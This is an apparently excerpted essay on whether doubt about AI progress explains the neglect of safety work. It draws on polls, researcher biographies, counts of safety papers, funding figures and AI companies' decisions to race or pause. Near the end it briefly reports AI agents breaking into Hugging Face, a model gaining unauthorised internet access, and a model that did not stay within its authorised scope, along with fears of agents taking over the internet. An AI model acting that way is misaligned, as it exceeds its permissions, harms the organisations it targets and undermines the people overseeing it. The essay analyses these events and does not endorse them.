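This somewhat supports Severin Field's suggestion that many people are unconcerned about AI because they have not come across the arguments. But the newcomers were about as worried as everyone else before the event, and people who choose to attend an event about the risk of AI killing everyone are probably more worried than most to begin with.

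The study also had no control group, and the speaker was one of its authors. Audience members may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate how persuasive the event was.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement was already too high to rise much. Respondents also did not have to say what they would give up for this priority or do about it.

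The two studies don't show that arguments about danger work better than dates. Menon and Zhang's participants were a broad group of adults who read a short text, while the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an hour on the subject. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask when people expected advanced AI, so part of the change could have come from people deciding during the talk that it would arrive sooner.

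### Worried voters with other priorities

Polls about AI measure several different things. Someone may believe that AI will transform society and want the government to regulate it, but still vote based on the price of petrol because AI is less salient to them.

In 2025, many Americans already expected AI to matter a great deal. In a Gallup survey described in BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 56% said it would have more influence on society than the internet. Respondents were evenly divided between calling AI the latest in a long line of technological advances that people would learn to use (49%) and calling it very different and a threat to humans and society (49%).

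Of the people who used generative AI every day, 71% chose the reassuring answer, compared with 35% of those who never used it. This may be because enthusiasts use AI more. Still, the daily users were the least worried, which is some evidence against the idea that people will worry about AI once they see what it can do.

Concern was widespread well before then. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans' sense of threat from AI rose between 2021 and 2023. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Worry then grew slowly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. By October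 2026, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a new poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. These polls all asked about the speed of development, though in different words:

| Poll | Preferred caution | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 72% would slow development down | 8% would speed it up |
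| Fox News, December 2025 | about 80% wanted careful development | about 20% wanted rapid development |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% said development was too fast | 8% said it was too slow |

Three months before the last of these polls, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table shows no surge in caution afterwards, but the differences in wording between polls could hide a moderate rise. In 2023, most people already wanted AI companies to slow down, so fewer people were left to persuade.

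In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Few of these people treated AI as a leading political issue. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites a Fox News poll from the previous month that asked voters to name the country's most important issue in their own words. At most 1% named AI. Kestin and Soares note that in the July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People could agree with that statement and still consider inflation, health care or another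 issue more important.

Polls before the midterm elections of November 2026 show where AI stood after the July break-in. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters which of 16 issues were very important to their vote. AI came eleventh:

| Issue | Very important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 84% |
| The future of democracy | 73% |
| Healthcare | 68% |
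| Abortion | 46% |
| Gun policy | 45% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% |

The 44% of voters who called AI very important is a high share for an issue that hardly anyone named in April, and it is about the same as for guns and abortion. But voters could call any number of issues very important. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter chose about eight. The April question allowed only one answer, so we can't tell from these two polls how much AI's salience rose over the summer.

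AI also ranked behind the cost of living in other polls. About eight in ten voters wanted Congress to make lowering living costs a high priority, while about four in ten wanted the same for new AI laws, according to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest among voters' priorities in a Gallup poll. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of voters chose the cost of living as their top issue, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration, so at most 13% chose AI or any other issue.

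One reason for AI's low rank may be that people expect it to harm others more than themselves, so they can believe the harm is near and serious without voting on it. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally. Similarly, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, yet *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

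Fear of falling behind China may also limit what worried people ask for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down, and many apparently saw no conflict between that and outpacing China. When the AP-NORC poll asked separately about competing with China and human control of AI, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control.

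Political party seems to matter too. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. But by October, 54% of American voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote in the Pew survey, against 34% of those backing Republicans. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some Republicans may have been following his lead. They may also have been more doubtful about AI's abilities, but these polls didn't cover when people expected advanced AI, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

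Voters had stronger feelings about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Pew found that 61% disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked such leaders. A data centre is a visible building in a particular place, so residents can campaign against it without having a view about HLMI. Politicians who respond by blocking data centres may slow AI somewhat, but that doesn't fund safety research.

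*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points, a threshold it calls arbitrary, and people blame AI. If the prediction is right, AI could become a leading issue without anyone changing their mind about when HLMI will arrive. Voters who had just lost their jobs would probably ask for work or income before they asked for safety research.

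## Safety work before and after ChatGPT

Within a year of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, researchers had brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* found that Americans surveyed in spring 2023 expected sentient AI sooner than those surveyed in late 2021. If doubt about AI progress had been holding back safety work, that work should have increased a lot from 2023 onwards.

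Safety work increased after ChatGPT, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from people changing their beliefs about AI. Safety research was already growing before 2022. Funding, campaigning and the AI systems available for study also changed at about the same time as people's expectations.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio both became alarmed about AI in 2023 and said they had expected its development to take much longer.

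Hinton left Google that May. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes his interview with the *New York Times*, in which he said he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

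In a December 2024 interview, Hinton said more explicitly that he had always thought "superintelligence was a long way off and we could worry about it later" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Nobel Prize website). He added that most people don't think about the problem until it gets close, and that he now wanted a lot of basic research on whether people can stay in control of machines smarter than themselves.

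That is close to the doubt explanation, and it comes from someone whose conduct the explanation is meant to cover. But Hinton had also given a different reason. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he quoted Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Someone who gives that answer already accepts that the technology could be dangerous, and expecting it sooner would not have made the research less interesting.

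Hinton explains companies' behaviour differently from his own. In 2023 he said that Google had been careful until Microsoft started a race (The Decoder). By March 2026 he was saying that companies were focused on short-term profits (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). So even if doubt about AI explains why he came late to AI safety, he doesn't think it is what keeps companies from taking precautions now.

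Hinton's forecast has hardly moved since 2023. In the Nobel interview he gave a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI within 4 to 19 years. A year earlier he had said 5 to 20 years, so both ranges cover the same calendar dates. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* nonetheless called the newer estimate a significant acceleration.

Bengio described his change of mind in much more detail. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, recalled several reasons for having left safety to others:

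- He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away.
- He expected society to gain a great deal from AI well before then.
- He thought it was difficult to design safety mechanisms for systems that nobody had invented yet.
- He was "looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes, and felt good about his work.

The first three reasons correspond to doubt, outcome optimism and the belief that early work is useless. In Bengio's case, the second and third partly depended on the first. He expected the benefits to come first because he thought human-level AI was so far off, and for the same reason he imagined that it would be quite unlike the systems in his laboratory. When he corrected his estimate of when it would arrive, all three reasons weakened, as we would expect if doubt was the root cause.

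The order of events also supports the doubt explanation. Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. He understood the argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI, but he carried on with his research because he thought the danger was far off. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, then grew more impressed over the next month or two. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning he thought such systems lacked. He came to believe, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. That nearer date, together with the argument he already understood, led him to change what he did.

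Bengio then signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and began reading more about AI safety. That November he took charge of an international scientific report on AI's risks, according to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*.

Bengio's fourth reason complicates this. He wrote that researchers find it painful to think they may have contributed to something destructive, so they look for comfort in reassuring arguments. A long timeline is reassuring, and he may have believed in one partly because it let him carry on. If so, his doubt was a result of his reluctance as well as a cause of his inaction. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, which suggests he had to do more than revise his timeline.

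LeCun saw the same systems and was not alarmed. The researchers who explained themselves in public are probably not typical, because those who shortened their timelines but kept working as before had little reason to publish an essay about it. Many researchers seem to have reacted this way, since support for more safety research hardly rose between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

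*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The researchers surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and asked another 504 the same questions a year later, about six months after it.

| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
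|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points in one year, a large increase that the makeup of the samples doesn't explain. The 2023 group contained slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered support.

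But the officials did not significantly change their support for specific policies or their expectations of what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, including its effects on jobs, surveillance and war. If ChatGPT had persuaded them that AI would soon be far more powerful, they should have expected larger effects by 2050. They may have come to feel that somebody should be in charge of AI more because they were constantly hearing about it than because their beliefs about it had changed.

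But this survey was much better at detecting a change in general support than in support for particular policies. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so about 170 people answered each policy question in each year. With groups that small, Hatz and colleagues could easily have missed a rise of ten percentage points. Their main questions also didn't ask when officials expected advanced AI, so we can't compare those who changed their timelines with those who didn't.

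Legislators also proposed more AI bills. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, 440% more than the year before, and 14 of them became law. Many of these laws covered narrow subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising and police use of AI. They are evidence that politicians were paying attention to AI, but a deepfake law does very little to reduce the risks of transformative AI.

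### Safety's share of research papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* contains the newest count of safety papers. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Its "safety" category covers work on the most advanced systems and on AI that pursues unintended goals, while fairness and truthfulness have their own categories.

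| Conference year | Safety's share | Number of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Safety's share was already rising before ChatGPT, so the increase after 2022 has to be compared with that trend. The share grew by about 42% a year between 2019 and 2022, and at that rate it would have reached 3.9% in 2026. But the 2019 figure is based on nine papers. If we start from 2020, the growth rate is 16% a year and the projection for 2026 is 1.8%. The actual share was between two and five times as high as these projections, so something sped up the field's growth. The timing of the 2024 jump also roughly fits a response to ChatGPT,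 because researchers need months to do a study and get it accepted.

Most of the new papers came from people outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one. This is what we would expect if people had neglected safety because they doubted AI, since researchers who had not been interested in safety would join once they saw what AI could do.

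We would also see this if safety had become fashionable or commercially useful. Over the whole period, the largest topic was interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, with 457. Companies want models that do what customers ask, so they have reason to pay for some of that research whether or not they fear a catastrophe. Only nine papers were on control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad. The authors say that much safety work never goes to conferences, and that they did not measure how relevant each paper was to extreme risks.

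An older count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a very broad definition of safety and covers a much larger collection of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO had previously found slightly less than 2% for 2017 to 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). These figures don't really conflict with the conference data, in which safety's share was still only 1.5% at the end of 2023 and most of the rise came later.

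The figures by country in ETO's *AI safety* are harder to reconcile with the idea that alarm about AI drove the growth. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. The United States had the slowest growth of the ten countries listed, even though its researchers were closest to ChatGPT and to much of the public argument about extinction. It may have started from a higher base, and ETO counts only articles in English. Still, India's increase seems more likely to have come from the general expansion of AI research than from a sudden fear of superintelligence.

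The ETO figures also show how safety work can grow several-fold without gaining on the rest of AI. Suppose researchers publish 5,000 AI papers in 2018, including 100 about safety. The number of safety papers then grows by 312%, to 412 in 2023. If the whole field grows at the same rate, to 20,600 papers, safety's share is still 2%. If the whole field instead grows sixfold, to 30,000 papers, safety's share falls to 1.4%.

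Whether safety would be less neglected in that case depends on the kind of work it needs. If a single method would work on every AI system, researchers have to discover it only once, and 412 papers a year would bring it closer than 100 would, whatever other researchers were doing. But if each new kind of model needs its own tests and repairs, safety work has to keep pace with the models, and a flat share means it has not caught up at all.

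### Staff and money

The number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations rose from roughly 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600, while the number working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 to 500. These rough estimates leave out many university researchers who don't belong to a safety organisation, and they rely on guesses about how many employees of larger organisations work on safety.

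Most of the growth in technical staff might have happened without ChatGPT. A 2022 projection based on the earlier growth rate was 484 technical staff in 2025, and the later count was 620, or 28% more. The fivefold rise on the policy side looks more like a response to the events of 2023, when governments suddenly wanted advice about AI.

Donations seem to have risen fastest several years after ChatGPT. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, planned to donate $100 million in 2026. The bulletin warns that many of its numbers are best guesses, and that it may count money twice when one funder gives through another. Donors who changed their minds in 2023 could have needed time to find organisations able to spend more, so the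 delay doesn't rule out a response to ChatGPT.

These sums are small compared with the AI industry's revenue. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, and Longview's $60 million was about 0.2% of that. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the forum LessWrong. Even if all of that had gone to AI safety, it would have been only about 3% of the three companies' revenue. Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for spending on AI development, and this comparison leaves out the companies' own safety spending, which may well be more than donors give.

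O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues wrote in *Expert Survey* (2025) that funding for research on AI reliability and security had increased but was still inadequate for the scale and urgency of the problem. They were arguing for more funding, so their judgement is not neutral.

### Government institutes

In 2016, the White House concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. But in November 2023, Britain brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test powerful models. Governments at the summit also commissioned the scientific report that Bengio leads. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member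 of its advisory panel.

This is some of the best evidence for the doubt explanation. Advocates of safety research had been making their case to governments for years, but governments built these institutions only after AI had visibly improved.

The emphasis changed in 2025. In February, France hosted the next major summit in the series, called it the AI Action Summit, and gave much more attention to investment and the benefits of AI. That month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government.

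By the end of 2024, researchers had again brought forward their forecast for HLMI. If beliefs about timelines determined how much governments cared about safety, governments should have been emphasizing it more. Competition with other countries and a new American administration that disliked regulation better explain the change.

The new names probably make the change look larger than it was. Both institutes continued to test models for dangerous abilities. The British institute dropped bias from its work, which left it more focused on the severe harms that worry people like Hinton. Singapore kept the old name for its institute and held a second international meeting on safety research in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the meeting was meant to encourage investment so that safety research keeps pace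 with AI's capabilities.

### What else changed

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been financing AI safety on a large scale, went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Some safety organisations therefore had less to spend in 2023 than they had expected. Without the bankruptcy, safety work might have grown faster after ChatGPT, which would have made the response to people's changed beliefs look larger.

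Open Philanthropy had supported AI safety for years before 2022, and 120 of the safety papers in the conference count acknowledge its funding, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. Some of the growth after 2022 therefore came from decisions by a foundation that had taken the risk seriously since before ChatGPT.

Researchers also had better systems to study. Bengio had thought it was hard to make an unknown kind of AI safe, but by 2023 he could examine models that he thought might lead to human-level AI. The subjects of safety papers changed accordingly. Between 2020 and 2022 the most common subject was adversarial robustness, stopping people from fooling a system with misleading inputs. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on testing models for dangerous abilities grew from almost nothing.

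O'Brien and colleagues found little sign that specialists think safety work is premature. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they asked 53 experts to rate areas of research by importance and by whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. All but one of the experts rated at least one area highly on both. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which is only possible once there are capable models to evaluate. Most of the experts had published on these subjects, so they were unlikely to call their own field hopeless. Some of the highest-ranked areas also had only three or four ratings.

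This evidence is about equally consistent with doubt about AI's potential and with the belief that early safety work is useless. The new systems may not fully explain the growth in safety work, because researchers already had language models to study before ChatGPT. OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and other groups published larger models over the next few years. Yet safety's share of conference papers rose only from 0.7% in 2020 to 1.0% in 2022. Those earlier models were much less capable, so researchers could learn less from them about how a dangerous system might behave. Still, having models to experiment on was apparently not enough by itself to attract many researchers.

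The effect of campaigning is the hardest to separate from that of ChatGPT. The March 2023 letter came out less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and Hinton left Google on May 1. At the end of May, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, a publication about AI, Hinton and Bengio signed first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies.

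Hatz and colleagues carried out their second survey in May and June 2023, while this was happening. We can't tell from it whether officials who had come to favour regulation were impressed by ChatGPT or frightened by Hinton. If the campaign mattered more than ChatGPT, the rise in support fits the silence explanation at least as well as the doubt explanation. Many people may already have been uneasy, and respected scientists may have made it acceptable to say so.

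### Whether ChatGPT could have passed without alarm

People could easily have found ChatGPT reassuring. It was useful and usually polite, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse many harmful requests. Officials might have concluded that AI was easy to control and organised a summit on spreading its benefits. Heads of AI companies could have dismissed talk of extinction, and senior academics might have decided that there was too little evidence to sign a warning. If people could have reacted this way, the alarm of 2023 depended on those who had spent years developing arguments and building organisations when there was still little evidence to cite.

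Bengio's experience partly supports this. He had known Russell's argument since 2019, and when he became worried, he could turn to existing AI safety literature. The Paris summit also shows that governments can meet about even more powerful AI and focus mainly on opportunities.

Evidence also supports Matthew Barnett's view that impressive language models deserve most of the credit for the new government attention. MIRI and others had warned about superintelligence for many years before 2022, but governments built nothing like the institutes of 2023. The public also didn't need campaigners to make it uneasy about AI, since a third of Americans already expected in 2018 that high-level machine intelligence would be harmful on balance.

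Both accounts could be right if it took both a capable AI system and people ready to explain its dangers to cause alarm. In that case, much of the earlier neglect depended on doubt about AI's capabilities, but removing that doubt would not have been enough to end the neglect, so doubt fails the test for a root cause. How far it falls short depends on how many people would have worried about ChatGPT without hearing the arguments first. Nobody can work that out from the events of 2023, because the warnings and the new systems reached most people within a few months of each other.

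## Believers who neglected safety and doubters who worked on it

Years before ChatGPT, some people already expected powerful AI, so they did not need a new system or a worried scientist to convince them. If they neglected safety anyway, then people could neglect it without doubting that powerful AI was coming. Other people worked on safety even though they thought powerful AI was far off, which suggests that doubt alone was not enough to make people neglect it.

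In the table below, "soon" means within about twenty years, and giving safety priority means making a real sacrifice for it, such as losing time or sales or changing careers. Most entries have dates because people's beliefs and conduct change.

| | Gave safety priority | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected powerful AI soon** | Yoshua Bengio since 2023; the researcher Paul Christiano; Anthropic when it delayed training in November 2026 | DeepMind's founders, 2010–2015; OpenAI in 2024; Elon Musk's company xAI; Anthropic when it revised its safety policy in February 2026; the Trump administration in 2026 |
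| **Did not expect it soon** | Stuart Russell, 2016–2019; the AAAI in 2016; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus | Andrew Ng in 2015; the White House in 2016 |

Bengio redirected his career when he began to expect advanced AI sooner. Christiano co-wrote an influential AI safety paper in 2016. Ten years later, he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

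In the bottom row, Ng and the White House both gave advanced AI being far off as a reason not to act, while the AAAI shared their doubts but still asked for safety research. The believers who did not give safety priority are harder to classify, since nearly all of them did some safety work.

### Founders who expected it early

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AI. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

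When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board. Google agreed but never published the members' names. DeepMind's best-known early safety paper, about designing agents that don't learn to resist interruption, appeared in 2016. By then, a third of the time between the company's founding and Legg's central date had passed. DeepMind may have done unpublished safety work, but safety was clearly a small part of its work.

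Hassabis later described a plan that may explain this. He hoped that as developers got close to AGI, they would stop improving their systems and bring in the world's best scientists and mathematicians to analyse them. This resembles Ord's argument that specific research is worth more when the danger is closer. The plan assumes that developers will recognise the right moment and that their competitors will let them stop, but it does not involve doubt about timelines.

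OpenAI's founders were already thinking about competition in 2015. That February, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December, acknowledging that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. Altman may therefore not have had a short timeline, but he still took the danger seriously, and this led him to start another competitor.

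In 2014 Musk said the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was five years away, or ten at most. That was too early if anything, so underestimating AI can't explain his later actions. He gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that year. In March 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Bengio, and by July he had announced xAI. xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without initially publishing a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticized the omission.

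OpenAI did contribute to safety research. In 2017 its researchers worked with DeepMind on training AI from human judgements, a method that later helped to make ChatGPT polite. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, set up a team to find ways of controlling it, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Ten months later the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power, even though OpenAI had publicly said that superintelligence could arrive by 2030.

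In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, teams that fear a rival will win take fewer precautions, even if none of them doubts that AI is coming. The founders behaved much like those teams, except that each seems to have thought AI would be safer in his own hands. This was a kind of outcome optimism limited to his own company.

### Anthropic's two decisions

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its leaders were also believers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he joined the field in 2014, quickly came to see serious risks, and was working on them by 2016. He hoped that a successful company with careful practices would push others to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". This strategy works better for a company that is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

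In a January 2026 essay, he warned of the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without quick intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a passage reproduced by Lockwood, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. The next month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

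Doubt about AI does not easily explain why Anthropic weakened a costly promise when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an extremely short AI timeline. The revision also introduced safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and the company was still funding a lot of safety research. But competition had made it less willing to stop. Quartz reported that Amodei had described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

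RogerDearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), used numbers to argue against a company stopping alone. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely, although the company would be glad if everyone slowed down together.

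This leaves out the effect of adding a competitor. Suppose the company has an even chance of finishing first, and its presence hurries everyone enough to lower both figures by ten percentage points. Racing then gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, no better than stopping. The commentator Zvi similarly objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was racing to get there first because it believed itself the only responsible lab. None of these people disagrees with Amodei about whether powerful AI is near.

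By autumn Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that in 6–12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress for both Anthropic and its competitors.

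Amodei also explained why he had opposed slowing down in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought developers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had worked on safety for years and expected powerful AI, yet he thought this precaution was premature. His case is good evidence that people can believe AI is near and still think early action is useless.

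In November Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier to improve later ones. The delay seems to have exceeded what the February policy required.

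Some people doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of training and was moving to the next stage of its normal cycle. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares eleven days before the announcement. But Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, which it would be unlikely to do just to disguise a routine gap.

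In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, because its rivals have less chance to catch up, but it has less to gain from slowing down alone. So Karpf's suspicion applies more to the September proposal than to the November delay.

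### Belief or incident

OpenAI held back several times in 2026 and did not always give the same reasons. On August 11, Muncaster (2026) reported the first pause in work on Astra, the company's next major model, in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. A week later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

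| Restraint in 2026 | Reason the company or its leader gave |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops using its models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, until it has checked each use | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra (August) | Astra's possible hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and keeps its largest planned run on hold (August) | Both the incident and Astra's ability |
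| Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and Amodei calls for slower progress (September) | Both the incident and faster AI progress |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model had gained unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | A wish for higher standards, with no incident |

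Incidents contributed to four of these seven decisions, and beliefs about capability contributed to three. Two decisions involved both. The shelved release, which Reuters reported citing the *Wall Street Journal*, followed bad behaviour in tests, before anyone outside had been harmed.

An incident can also change beliefs about capability, because agents that break into a company show that they are capable of it. But the leaders of these companies already expected very powerful AI soon, and had less reason to expect that their own models would attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. The incident probably did more to correct their optimism about how AI would behave than to change their timelines. It also brought investigations and bad publicity, which gave the companies reasons to be careful regardless of what anyone believed about AI.

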